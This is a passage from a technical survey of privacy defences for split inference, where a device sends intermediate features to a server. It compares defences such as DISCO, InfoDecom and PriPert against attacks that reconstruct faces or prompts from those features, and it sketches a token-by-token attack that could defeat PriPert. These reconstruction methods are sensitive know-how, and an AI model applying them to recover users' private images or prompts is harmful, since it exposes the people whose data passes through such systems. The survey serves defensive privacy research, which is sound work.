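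Using several shadow models makes the defence less dependent on one model design, and Zhou and colleagues plan to do this in future work. The owner can also repeatedly retrain the shadow models on protected features and recompute the perturbations. Both measures increase the computation needed to find the perturbations, and the attacker can still retrain after the last round. Adding fresh random noise to the computed shift would leave some uncertainty that retraining can't remove, but it would use up part of the allowed accuracy loss.

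Computing a separate perturbation for each image may require too much computation to be worthwhile, however well it protects privacy. Each step of gradient ascent requires a forward and a backward pass through the shadow model, so 40 steps take roughly 80 passes. If the shadow model is about as large as $f_c$, the defence requires around 80 times as much computation as $f_c$. If $f_c$ makes up more than about an eightieth of the whole network, the device could then run the entire network with less computation and send no features. In the ResNet-18 split, $f_c$ is far above that fraction, since the device already runs two of the four stages. Computing a perturbation for each image then makes sense only if the device lacks the memory for the remaining layers or its owner has no right to run them.

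A single step would need only two passes, but Wen and colleagues found that repeated steps protect better. A trained network that perturbs the features in one pass may be more practical. *Facial Data Minimization* (2023) processes face features with a shallow model. In a black-box test on LFW, this reduced the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.99 to 0.03 and their PSNR from 34.40 to 11.21 dB.

Before accepting the extra computation, an owner should adjust random noise and the computed perturbation until both reduce measured accuracy by the same amount, then train a new decoder on the features protected by each method. If the two decoders reconstruct the images about equally well, random noise is the better choice because it requires almost no computation on the device.

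## Removing information the task does not need

An owner who adds equal noise to every feature has to make it strong enough to hide everything the features describe, including detail the server never uses. For example, a camera used only to distinguish people from vehicles still sends features that record the colour of a coat and the pattern of the floor. If the device removes that detail first, weaker noise may be enough to hide the rest. In the two-coordinate example, replacing $x_2$ with 0 hid it completely without reducing accuracy.

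Real networks rarely separate the two kinds of information cleanly. The same detail also tends to appear in many features at once, so deleting one copy does not hide it. Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) found this repetition in *DISCO* even in a network trained to hide private information. Many of the feature maps, or channels, from its convolutional layers were near-copies of each other and still showed the layout of the face.

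### Dropping channels image by image

DISCO adds a small filter network to the device, which works out from each image's features which channels to drop. For each image, the device does the following:

1. It cuts the image into 64 tiles, enlarges each tile to the size of the whole image, and turns it into a single map with a convolution. Singh and colleagues want each channel to describe a different part of the picture, so that dropping it removes something the other channels lack.
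2. It runs the stack of 64 maps through the on-device network $f_c$.
3. It runs the filter network on the resulting features to get a score for every channel.
4. It sets the lowest-scoring channels to zero and sends the rest unchanged. The pruning ratio $R$ controls how many channels it drops.

The convolutions in $f_c$ mix the 64 maps again in step 2, so a dropped channel probably doesn't correspond to one missing tile.

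The filter network learns by competing with a shadow model $S$, which tries to reconstruct the image from the features that remain. Training uses two losses:

$$L_{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_s(z'),y),\qquad L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|S(z')-x\|_1$$

The shadow model minimises $L_{\text{rec}}$, while the filter network minimises $\rho L_{\text{task}}-L_{\text{rec}}$, where $\rho$ sets the weight of accuracy. Both $f_c$ and $f_s$ learn from $L_{\text{task}}$ alone. Singh and colleagues do not train $f_c$ on the reconstruction loss, so that only the filter network learns to hide the image and it can be reused with other on-device networks. To hide an attribute such as race instead of the whole image, the owner replaces $S$ with a classifier of that attribute.

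The owner can change $R$ after training, for instance to drop more channels at night than during the day. But the server network must already be trained on features with several pruning ratios, which requires the operator's cooperation.

In the original test on faces, DISCO lowered accuracy from 97.35% to 95.66% and the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.88 to 0.38. A network trained directly against a simulated attacker, without a filter, kept 97.15% accuracy but lowered SSIM only to 0.68. Gaussian noise strong enough to stop the attack reduced accuracy to near chance. DISCO's results were good for 2020, and its loss of 1.69 points is within a two-point limit.

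However, the SSIM scores come from a search attack. Singh and colleagues also trained a decoder on pairs of images and protected features, and it reconstructed DISCO's images much better than the search did. They judged that the faces in its reconstructions no longer looked like the same people. But Wang, Ji and colleagues were able to identify many people from DISCO's features in their Crafter tests, using a further-trained decoder. Researchers have since attacked DISCO with flow matching (see the section on testing a defence).

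Choosing channels also can't hide information the task depends on. When the server had to detect smiles and the filter network had to hide whether the mouth was open, the attacker's accuracy at predicting this fell only from 81.4% to 78.3%.

### The positions of the kept features

Many split systems send only the largest features and set the rest to zero, mainly to save bandwidth. Some researchers have argued that this also improves privacy, because the server receives fewer numbers. In August 2026, Hoefler and colleagues tested this idea on the split ResNet-18 by keeping only the largest 5% of its features (409 of 8,192).

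A message of this kind contains the positions of the kept features and their values. Hoefler and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each part. They tested the positions alone by replacing every kept feature with a 1, and the values alone by moving them to new random positions for each image. They left the server network unchanged. "Identified" is the share of reconstructed faces that a face-recognition network matched to the correct person out of 211.

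| What the device sends | Accuracy, small photographs | SSIM | Accuracy, faces | SSIM | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 53.1% | 0.559 | 75.0% | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5% | 52.2% | 0.435 | 74.0% | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Their positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 63.0% | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Their values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 20.0% | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 15.5% | 0.142 | 18.0% | 0.276 | 0.6% |

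Dropping 95% of the features is a partial defence. It lowers accuracy by about one point and makes reconstruction worse, but still leaves a quarter of the people identifiable. Almost everything the decoder recovers comes from the positions of the remaining features, and removing all their values lowers SSIM on the small photographs (the TinyImageNet dataset) by only 0.007.

As a control, Hoefler and colleagues placed the values at random positions. Reconstructions from these had an SSIM of 0.145, the same as always guessing the average image. Because a convolutional decoder might be bad at reading scattered values, they also tried two networks designed for unordered sets of numbers, each with at least nine times as many weights. These did no better (SSIM 0.144), so the values by themselves reveal almost nothing about a particular photograph.

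The positions reveal so much because each feature responds to a particular pattern at a particular place. If the feature for a slanted edge in the top left corner is among the strongest 5%, the image probably has a slanted edge there. The decoder needs both the pattern and the place. SSIM fell to 0.136 when Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the channels but kept the locations, and to 0.132 when they shuffled the locations within each channel. The list of positions takes up at most about 2,350 bits (290 bytes) per image, while each undefended feature takes up 16 bits.

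The positions also identify people outside the decoder's training data. When Hoefler and colleagues trained the decoder on one group of people and tested it on another, the recognition network still identified the right person from the positions alone 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate for guessing, and ranked the right person in its top five 45.3% of the time.

An owner who tested this defence only with a search attack would miss how much a trained decoder can recover. On faces, the search reached an SSIM of 0.076 from the positions, while the decoder reached 0.751. With only 100 training images, the decoder did better than the search on the small photographs, and it worked equally well on kinds of object it had never seen.

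Any defence that zeroes different features for different images therefore has to account for what the positions of the zeros reveal. Encrypting the list of positions in transit doesn't hide it from the server, which needs the list to run $f_s$. The positions reveal nothing if the device picks them at random for each image, but then the server can no longer use the features. They also reveal nothing if they are the same for every image, but a decoder can then learn to read the values. The unmodified server's accuracy was also only 11% when the device sent a fixed fifth of the features, though retraining the server might recover some of the lost accuracy. Rounding features instead of zeroing them offers little protection, since rounding every feature to 4 bits left an SSIM of 0.538 at an accuracy of about 45%.

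Hoefler and colleagues did not test removing whole channels, as DISCO does. The choice of which channels to remove can reveal much less than the choice of single features. If the device drops 38 of 64 channels, for example, the choice carries at most 59 bits. The bigger weakness is probably that the remaining channels arrive complete, with both values and positions.

### Dropping, merging and shuffling image patches

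A vision transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, one for each patch. The device can drop some tokens at random, merge similar ones, or shuffle them before sending them. Shuffling looks effective against an ordinary decoder, which expects each token in its usual place. When Leggio and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the image classifier ViT-B/16, the average SSIM of that decoder's reconstructions fell from 0.700 to 0.246.

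However, each token still contains traces of its original position. Leggio and colleagues built an attack that uses them in three steps:

1. A small transformer predicts where each token came from, and the attacker puts it back there.
2. A second network fills in the missing tokens from the ones that arrived.
3. An ordinary decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

This attack reconstructed images from shuffled tokens about as well as an ordinary decoder did from tokens in the right order. Shuffling randomises only the order of the tokens, and the attacker can work out the original order from the tokens themselves.

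Dropping and merging tokens protect better because they discard some of the content. How much they protect depends on how the network was trained. With ViT-B/16, which was trained as a classifier, they degraded the reconstructions substantially only at the later split points. With MAE-B/16, which has the same architecture but was first trained to fill in missing patches, the reconstructions kept an SSIM above 0.5 at every depth. In one setting, the device dropped 40 tokens after each of the first four blocks and sent only 37 of about 200. The blocks exchange information between tokens, so the remaining tokens probably contain some information about the dropped patches.

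Leggio and colleagues chose the number of tokens to remove by maximising a score that weights accuracy more heavily than privacy. This works like a penalty weight and doesn't keep the loss of accuracy within a stated limit. An owner with a strict limit may have to remove fewer tokens, which makes an attacker's reconstructions more accurate.

Their own defence, which removes the position tags, retrains the on-device blocks one at a time. Each block learns to make the server's output match what it was before:

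$$\min\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_s(\bar f_c(x)),\,f_s(f_c(x))\bigr)$$

Here $\bar f_c$ is the new on-device network and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities. The owner needs the weights of $f_s$ to compute gradients through it but doesn't change them.

Combining this with shuffling kept SSIM between 0.355 and 0.385 on ViT-B/16, with accuracy between 78.3% and 81.4% depending on the split point. Leggio and colleagues retrained every part of their attack on the defended features, which makes the result more convincing than most. The protection weakened with depth on MAE-B/16, where SSIM rose from 0.384 after block 2 to 0.501 after block 8.

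They also tried training the on-device network against a network that predicts token positions. On MAE-B/16 this lowered SSIM after block 8 to 0.377 and reduced accuracy by one point. On ViT-B/16 it lowered SSIM to between 0.211 and 0.290, but accuracy was 6 to 13 points below that of the simpler defence.

### InfoDecom: removing detail before adding noise

When the device runs less of the network, its features contain more of the image, so it takes more noise to hide it. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) addresses this case by removing two kinds of information before adding noise.

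The first is the part of the image that people see most easily. As in JPEG compression, the device divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, one for each spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. The device deletes the coefficients with the largest amplitudes, mostly low frequencies, and passes the rest to $f_c$ (54 of the 64 in the main setting).

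The second is whatever the features contain beyond what the task needs. To suppress it, Deng and colleagues retrain the on-device network to minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-z_j\|^2$$

where $z_j$ belongs to another image chosen at random. The second term pulls the features of different images together, which makes them harder to tell apart, while the cross-entropy keeps them different enough to classify. The server network trains at the same time on the cross-entropy alone.

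The device then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\det(J^{\top}J)^{1/(2d)}}{e^{F}\sqrt{2\pi e}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The numerator measures how far the features move when the image changes slightly, averaged over all directions of change. $F$ is the owner's target for leakage, measured in FSInfo, a scale that Deng and colleagues derive from Fisher information (see the section on lower bounds). Lowering $F$ by 1 multiplies the noise by about 2.7.

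The formula prevents training from reducing the distance between features just by making all of them smaller, which would remove no information. If the features shrink by half, so do the derivatives and the noise, and nothing changes for the server or the attacker.

Deng and colleagues split ResNet-18 after its first convolutional layer and attacked it with a trained decoder. With $F=-1$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.3% and the decoder's mean squared error was 0.0843. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so this error equals 0.021 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, or a PSNR of 16.8 dB. The following table shows the results when they left out one part at a time.

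| Version | Accuracy | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without deleting low frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without pulling features together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

The second row is the best evidence for removing information first. Without that step, the same leakage target requires more noise, and accuracy falls by more than ten points for nearly the same reconstruction error. The last row is less encouraging because the noise, which provides the theoretical guarantee, hardly affected this decoder.

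Even the complete version gives only moderate protection. When the device kept just 18 coefficients, the classifier did no better than chance and the attacker's error was 0.249, so an error of 0.0843 is about a third of what an attacker with no useful information would get. Keeping 41 coefficients raised the error to 0.150 and lowered accuracy to 69.1%. The loss of accuracy is also large. Undefended networks of this kind classify CIFAR-10 with more than 90% accuracy, so InfoDecom probably exceeds a two-point limit on accuracy loss many times over.

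On CelebA faces, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, accuracy was 96.9% and the error was about 0.19. Accuracy was almost four points lower with weaker noise, which suggests that separate training runs differ by several points. The method takes 6.64 milliseconds per CelebA image, compared with 0.26 for the on-device layers alone, because the device has to estimate the derivatives for each image.

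### Penalties for retraining the on-device network

Several older methods also retrain the on-device network and differ mainly in what they penalise. NoPeek penalises distance correlation, which is high when images that differ a lot also have features that differ a lot. ResSFL penalises the success of a simulated attacker. *PATROL* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does the same and also penalises any on-device block whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. SiftFunnel, the method in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, penalises distance correlation, similarity between channels, and the total size of the features.

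PATROL and SiftFunnel also change the architecture. PATROL removes channels or blocks from the on-device network so that the device has room for deeper layers, whose features contain less of the image. On photographs of vehicles, Ding and colleagues cut the size of the on-device part by 66.7% and lost 3.1% of accuracy, while the attacker's PSNR fell by 11.9%. SiftFunnel narrows the last on-device layers, sometimes to only two channels, and adds layers on the server to compensate. Its accuracy falls by about 3% on average.

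Some of these penalties can fall without making the features harder to invert. Suppose $f_c$ divides all its features by ten and $f_s$ multiplies them by ten again. The transmitted features are smaller and change less when the image changes, so PATROL's penalty on strong reactions and SiftFunnel's penalty on size both go down, but a decoder can also multiply the features by ten. Combining the penalties makes this problem less likely, because distance correlation does not change with scale and a simulated attacker can adapt to the rescaling.

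### Conditional entropy maximisation

Xia and colleagues derive their penalty from a bound on the error of every possible attacker. Let $\xi$ be the best attacker's mean squared error per pixel value, and let $d$ be the number of pixel values. Then

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x\mid z')}{d}\right)$$

where $H(x\mid z')$ is the conditional entropy of the image given the features. The proof takes three steps:

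1. For a given covariance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution. If $C$ is the covariance of the images that fit $z'$, their entropy is at most $\tfrac12\ln\bigl((2\pi e)^d\det C\bigr)$.
2. The determinant of $C$ is the product of its eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, so $\det C\le(\mathrm{tr}\,C/d)^d$.
3. The trace is the best attacker's total squared error for this $z'$. Averaging over $z'$ gives $H(x\mid z')\le\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi e\,\xi)$, which rearranges to the bound.

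Doubling the guaranteed error requires half a bit of extra uncertainty per pixel value, or 1,536 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound can be far below the true error when some parts of the input are much harder to recover from the features than others. In the two-coordinate example with unlimited noise on $x_2$, the attacker's errors are 0.004 and 1, so the true average error is about 0.5. The bound is their geometric mean, about 0.063.

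To use the bound in training, Xia and colleagues need a formula for the conditional entropy. They add Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_p$ to the features, so that $H(x\mid z')=H(x)-I(z;z')$. Since $H(x)$ depends only on the images, the owner just has to reduce $I(z;z')$. They approximate the features before noise as a mixture of Gaussian clusters with shares $\pi_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$, for which

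$$I(z;z')\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i\left(-\ln\pi_i+\frac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the training term. Its first part measures how much an attacker learns from knowing which cluster an image belongs to, and its second part measures how much detail within the cluster survives the noise. Xia and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. At that strength, a single feature whose variance within a cluster is 0.01 keeps about 2.0 bits of detail. If training reduces the variance to 0.001, the feature keeps only 0.7 bits.

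The formula does not include the cluster centres, so training can pull images of the same class together while keeping different classes apart. Xia and colleagues fit the clusters to all the training features at the start of each pass over the data and update them after every batch. They add the term, with a weight of 16, to the loss of an existing defence. The device does no extra work at inference.

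They tested the term on seven existing defences, against two attackers that were trained on the defended features and had full access to the on-device network. Adding the term to a defence raised the attacker's mean squared error by a reported average of 12.9% to 48.2%. Each figure is an average over the seven defences and, it appears, over the two attackers. The lowest is for CIFAR-10 images at inference. The highest is for the FaceScrub photographs that the network was trained on, which matter less to a camera's owner than new ones. For new FaceScrub photographs, the increase was 40.1%.

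These gains are small in PSNR terms, since a 12.9% increase in error lowers PSNR by about 0.5 dB and a 48.2% increase lowers it by 1.7 dB. However, the term barely changed average accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 88.91% without it and 88.92% with it. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results against a trained decoder on new images, with the first two convolutional layers of the classifier VGG11 on the device. Every defence includes a bottleneck, a narrow layer with eight channels.

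| Defence | Accuracy | Attacker's error | Accuracy with new term | Error with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | – | – |
| Bottleneck only | 90.87% | 0.0041 | 90.69% | 0.0058 |
| Distance correlation, as in NoPeek | 89.52% | 0.0082 | 89.80% | 0.0093 |
| ResSFL | 89.68% | 0.0240 | 90.11% | 0.0251 |
| PATROL | 89.58% | 0.0293 | 89.67% | 0.0335 |
| Noise and a simulated attacker | 87.78% | 0.0336 | 87.62% | 0.0355 |

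The choice of defence matters much more than the added term. Training against a simulated attacker raises the reconstruction error far more than penalising distance correlation does, for about the same accuracy. An owner willing to lose at most two points of accuracy would choose ResSFL with the new term, which loses 1.75. Its reconstruction error of 0.0251 is slightly higher than InfoDecom's 0.021, and its accuracy is much better. However, InfoDecom leaves only one convolutional layer on the device, and the networks and decoders differ.

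Faces are harder to protect because the server has to recognise the person, so the task needs much of the information the owner would like to hide. On FaceScrub, the undefended network had an accuracy of 86.69%, and ResSFL and PATROL each lost about seven points. Only the bottleneck kept the loss within two points, but even with the new term, the attacker's reconstruction error was just 0.0035, or a PSNR of about 24.5 dB.

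The bound doesn't certify any of these results, because nobody knows $H(x)$ for photographs and real features only roughly follow a mixture of Gaussians. Xia and colleagues replace $H(x)$ with a constant of their choice. An owner can use the term to judge whether one version of a network probably leaks less than another, but not to determine how large the best attacker's error will be. Both attackers also learned from the task's own images, and neither started from a large pretrained image generator, whereas FIA-Flow does.

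## Protecting the activations of a language model

Researchers have tested most of the defences so far on images. Text is harder to protect because a prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The device looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, runs the first few blocks of the language model on these embeddings, and sends one feature vector per token. Papers on language models usually call these features activations.

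An attacker who recovers an embedding with a small error can usually still identify the exact word by rounding to the nearest embedding in the table, whereas a small error in a recovered pixel remains.

To see how much error this rounding can correct, suppose the device sends the embeddings themselves, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each of 1,024 coordinates. If a wrong token's embedding is at distance $d$ from the right one, the noisy embedding is closer to the wrong one only when the noise in that direction exceeds $d/2$. This happens with probability $\Phi(-d/(2\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

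With $d=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the noise vector has a length of about 3.2, more than three times the distance between the tokens. But its component along any one line is typically only 0.1, so the probability that a given wrong token is closer than the right one is about 3 in 10 million. Even with 150,000 wrong tokens at that distance, the attacker picks the right one at least 95% of the time. If $\sigma$ doubles to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.6% for each wrong token, and on average about 930 of them are closer than the right one. Protection therefore appears fairly suddenly as the noise grows. But the server's answers also depend on which words the prompt contains, so they tend to fail at about the same noise level.

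### ActInv: searching for the prompt

Fan and Wang adapted the search attack to text in ActInv (May 2026). The attacker is the server, which has the weights of the on-device network $f_c$:

1. Fill every position of a guessed prompt with the embedding of a random token.
2. Run the guess through $f_c$ and measure the angle between its features and the received ones.
3. Adjust all the embeddings together to reduce the angle, and repeat 2,000 times.
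4. Replace each embedding with the nearest one in the table.

With the first five blocks on the device, the attack's token precision was above 98% in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and at least 95.7% in the rest. The models were Qwen3 and Falcon3, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and the prompts were general questions and patients' conversations with doctors. On Qwen3-8B, the attack took 7.2 minutes per prompt on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, reading everyone's prompts would take a lot of computation, but an attacker could still target one person.

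A trained decoder is much faster and doesn't need the model's weights. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) trained a small network to predict the token behind each feature vector. When the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, it recovered over 90% of tokens at every depth they tested in four language models. When trained on Wikipedia text, it still recovered 81% to 86% of the tokens in prompts with personal details, using features from the very end of the language model. With only one query per vocabulary token, the attack recovered more than half the tokens from early layers. Splitting the model at a deeper layer therefore helps much less than it does in an image classifier, whose last layers discard most of the picture.

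The share of recovered tokens can overstate an attack's success. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) recovered 94.2% of tokens from GPT-2 split after its sixth layer, but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages in full. This is roughly the share expected if errors were independent ($0.942^{32} \approx 0.15$). Much of the text can still leak even when few passages are recovered perfectly. In a test during training, Politis and Pappas blended each feature vector with a secret decoy. The attacks recovered at most 1.5% of passages perfectly, but they still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about half to two thirds of the names.

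### Noise hides the prompt only when it ruins the answer

Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise to the features and ran ActInv on the noisy features. They also had GPT-4o score the language model's answers from 0 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style, and averaged the five scores. The table gives the results for general questions.

| Noise level | Qwen3-0.6B: token precision | Answer quality | Falcon3-1B: token precision | Answer quality |
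|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, the prompt stays almost fully readable until the noise makes the answers useless. Falcon3-1B is worse for the owner, because its answers become useless while the attacker can still recover most of the prompt. Noise probably harms the attack less than the answers because the attacker's search can take 2,000 steps to look for tokens that fit the noisy features, whereas the server network runs once, on features unlike those it was trained on.

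In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026), Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh saw a similar pattern on LLaMA-2-7B when they added noise after every on-device layer. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token as perplexity, where a value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On airline reviews, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered attack accuracy only from 84.0% to 79.3%, but raised perplexity from 17.6 to 75.2. A standard deviation of 0.5 lowered attack accuracy to 31.5%, but raised perplexity to 2,958.

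Fresh noise still works when the attacker knows about it. *SpliTEE* (2026), which combines differential privacy with trusted hardware, describes an attacker who knows the noise mechanism and does only slightly better than one who doesn't. The informed attacker's token precision was 12.7%, below the 22% of tokens that two unrelated prompts from the same test set share on average. Those shared tokens are presumably mostly common words.

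### Split-and-Denoise: repairing the answer on the device

An earlier method, *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023), tried to avoid this trade-off by repairing the damage where the attacker can't see it. It keeps only the embedding table on the device. Without noise, this split offers no protection, because each embedding identifies one token. The device therefore adds a noise vector $n$, drawn with probability density proportional to $e^{-\eta\|n\|}$. If two tokens have embeddings at distance $d$, seeing the noisy vector changes the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^{\eta d}$. A smaller $\eta$ means more noise, and words with similar embeddings are the hardest to tell apart.

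The server runs the rest of the model and returns a vector that summarises the text. The device then passes this vector, the noisy embeddings and the noise through a denoising model to estimate what the server would have returned without noise. Only the device has the noise, so the denoising doesn't help the attacker.

Across the noise levels tested, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3% for BERT, 4.5% for T5 and 5.3% for GPT-2. An attack that picks the nearest embedding recovered less than 1% of BERT's tokens for $\eta$ up to 500. That attack ignores context, so an attacker who also used a language model to judge which words fit together might recover more.

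The accuracy results are weaker evidence than they seem. The smallest T5 model judged whether sentences were grammatical with 69% accuracy at $\eta=1$ and also at $\eta=0.001$, where the noise is a thousand times stronger. Since the accuracy didn't change, it probably comes from guessing the more common answer, or from the denoising model, which can subtract the noise and use the true embeddings. On a paraphrase task, GPT-2's AUC was between 0.54 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

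Mai and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy on larger models such as LLaMA needed improvement, and that errors would build up if the model generated text one token at a time. Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, consider the method unsuitable for generating text, which is now the main use of language models. They add that the embeddings of 1,024 tokens for Llama3-8B take up more than 16 MB. In their replacement, the device compresses each embedding and provides privacy by randomly rounding its entries to a few levels. The server expands the result and puts a few trained vectors in front of it to help the model cope with the noise. The device no longer needs a denoising model, but the server's operator has to cooperate.

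### PriPert: steering the search away from the prompt

Fan and Wang designed PriPert to mislead a search like ActInv while changing the features as little as possible. Let $e$ be the true embeddings, $z=f_c(e)$ the features, and $\delta$ the perturbation. The search looks for embeddings $\hat e$ that reproduce what the server received, so that $f_c(\hat e)=z+\delta$. The owner wants $\hat e$ to be far from $e$:

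$$\max_\delta\;\|\hat e-e\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\mu$$

To solve this, the owner has to know how a change in the features moves the recovered embeddings. Let $G(z)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the inverse of $f_c$ at $z$. Adding up the effect of $\delta$ along the path from $z$ to $z+\delta$ gives an integral, which PriPert approximates by averaging the matrices at the two ends:

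$$\hat e-e\approx M\delta,\qquad M=\tfrac12\bigl[G(z)+G(z+\delta)\bigr]$$

**With a bound on length** (the $L_2$ norm), the solution comes from the singular value decomposition $M=\sum_i s_iu_iv_i^\top$, in which the $u_i$ and the $v_i$ are each perpendicular unit vectors. It gives

$$\|M\delta\|^2=\sum_i s_i^2\,(v_i^\top\delta)^2$$

The sum is largest when the whole shift is along the direction with the largest singular value, so $\delta=\mu v_1$, and the recovered embeddings move by $\mu s_1$. This is the direction in which $f_c$ responds least to its input. For example, if $f_c$ multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.1 in the first feature moves the recovered input by 0.01, while the same shift in the second moves it by 1.

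**With a bound on the number of changed features** ($L_0$), PriPert ranks the entries of $M\delta$ by size, keeps the features at the top positions, and sets the others to zero. This version protected prompts better than the $L_2$ version at similar answer quality, so Fan and Wang used it in their main tests. The rule is best treated as a heuristic, because it isn't obvious why it solves the stated problem. Pushing the recovered embeddings far away would seem to require zeroing the features with the most influence, not keeping them.

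The next table compares this method with plain sparsification, which zeroes the features with the smallest values. Both methods set half the features to zero.

| Model and prompts | Token precision: plain | Token precision: PriPert | Answer quality: plain | Answer quality: PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, general | 92.9% | 37.3% | 2.36 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, medical | 96.9% | 49.4% | 1.89 | 2.17 |
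| Qwen3-30B, general | 97.4% | 47.8% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-30B, medical | 97.6% | 54.2% | 1.81 | 2.58 |

The quality scores for Qwen3-30B average only accuracy and completeness, so they can't be compared with those for the smaller model. PriPert protects against ActInv far better than plain sparsification in every row, and its answers are also better. However, in a separate test at the same ratio, PriPert's quality score is 2.36 instead of 2.92. If both scores are for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions, as the matching ROUGE-L scores suggest, PriPert's advantage in quality for that model and task may not be real.

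The answers also get noticeably worse. When PriPert zeroed only a tenth of the features, answer quality on general questions was 3.22 for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.75 for Qwen3-30B, so zeroing half of them lowers the larger model's quality by a full point out of four. On Falcon3-1B, quality fell to 1.19 while the attacker's token precision was still 58.5%.

PriPert took 4.37 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with 1.00 second for plain sparsification. A phone would be much slower. Fan and Wang estimate that the extra gradients take three times as much computation as the on-device forward pass. With five blocks on the device, the total computation is equivalent to running about 20 blocks, and Qwen3-0.6B has only 28. PriPert makes more sense for a large model that doesn't fit in the device's memory.

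Protecting only the sensitive words, about 4% of the tokens in the medical prompts, reduced the time to 1.16 seconds. But GPT-5 picked out those words, which requires sending the prompt to another server. To avoid this, the device would have to find the sensitive words itself.

### What PriPert's theorem leaves open

Fan and Wang also prove a lower bound on the attacker's error. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which $f_c$ stretches a change in its input, on the path between $e$ and $\hat e$. If the perturbation uses its whole budget, then

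$$\|\hat e-e\|\ge\frac{\mu}{C}$$

Their proof of this bound starts from $f_c(\hat e)=z+\delta$, so it covers only an attacker who reproduces the perturbed features exactly, although they describe the bound as independent of the attacker's strategy. An attacker who knows that the features are perturbed has no reason to reproduce them exactly.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between an attacker who only matches the features and one who knows the owner's rule. Suppose a token's embedding is +1 or −1 and $f_c$ multiplies it by 0.1, so the features are 0.1 and −0.1. With $\mu=0.3$, the owner sends −0.2 for +1 and 0.2 for −1. An attacker who finds the embedding whose feature is exactly −0.2 recovers −2, an error of 3, which equals $\mu/C$. An attacker who knows the rule recovers +1 from −0.2 without error.

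According to the theorem's second part, rounding can't recover the right token if $\mu>C\,d_{\min}/2$, where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest wrong token. The example satisfies this condition too, since $0.3>0.1$. But if the owner sends 0.4 for +1, an attacker who reproduces it exactly recovers 4, and the nearest token is still +1. The proof shows that the recovered embedding has moved by more than half the distance to the wrong token, but not that it has moved towards that token. The proof uses a lower bound on the distance to the wrong token as though it were an upper bound.

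The tests don't fill this gap. Fan and Wang treat ActInv as an adaptive attack because it compares vectors by the angle between them, and features set to zero add nothing to the dot product. But those positions still count toward the length of the attacker's guessed vector, which affects the angle. A better adaptive attacker would compare only the features that PriPert kept.

The features that PriPert does not zero reach the server unchanged, so the true prompt matches them exactly. In Qwen3, Falcon3 and most other text generators, the features of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server could try every vocabulary token in the first position, keep the one that matches, and move on to the second. For a prompt of 36 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this requires about 5.4 million guesses, each running one token through five blocks. This attack is feasible on a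 graphics card and should recover nearly the whole prompt even when PriPert zeroes 90% of the features. Fan and Wang ran a token-by-token attack called SipIt against Gaussian noise but do not report testing it against PriPert.

The positions of the zeros may also identify tokens, as they identified faces in the tests of Hoefler and colleagues. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 features per token. If half are zero, their positions can encode up to about 1,019 bits, and 18 bits are enough to specify any token in the vocabulary. PriPert computes the positions from the prompt by a fixed rule, so a decoder could learn to infer tokens from them.

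Fan and Wang ran the attack of Luo and colleagues against PriPert, but they don't report training a decoder on PriPert's outputs. The attack's score fell from 18.6% under plain sparsification to 1.9% under PriPert. However, it recovered only 43.1% of tokens without any defence, compared with over 90% in the original tests on other models. The decoder was probably poorly trained, so its low score is weak evidence that PriPert protects the activations.

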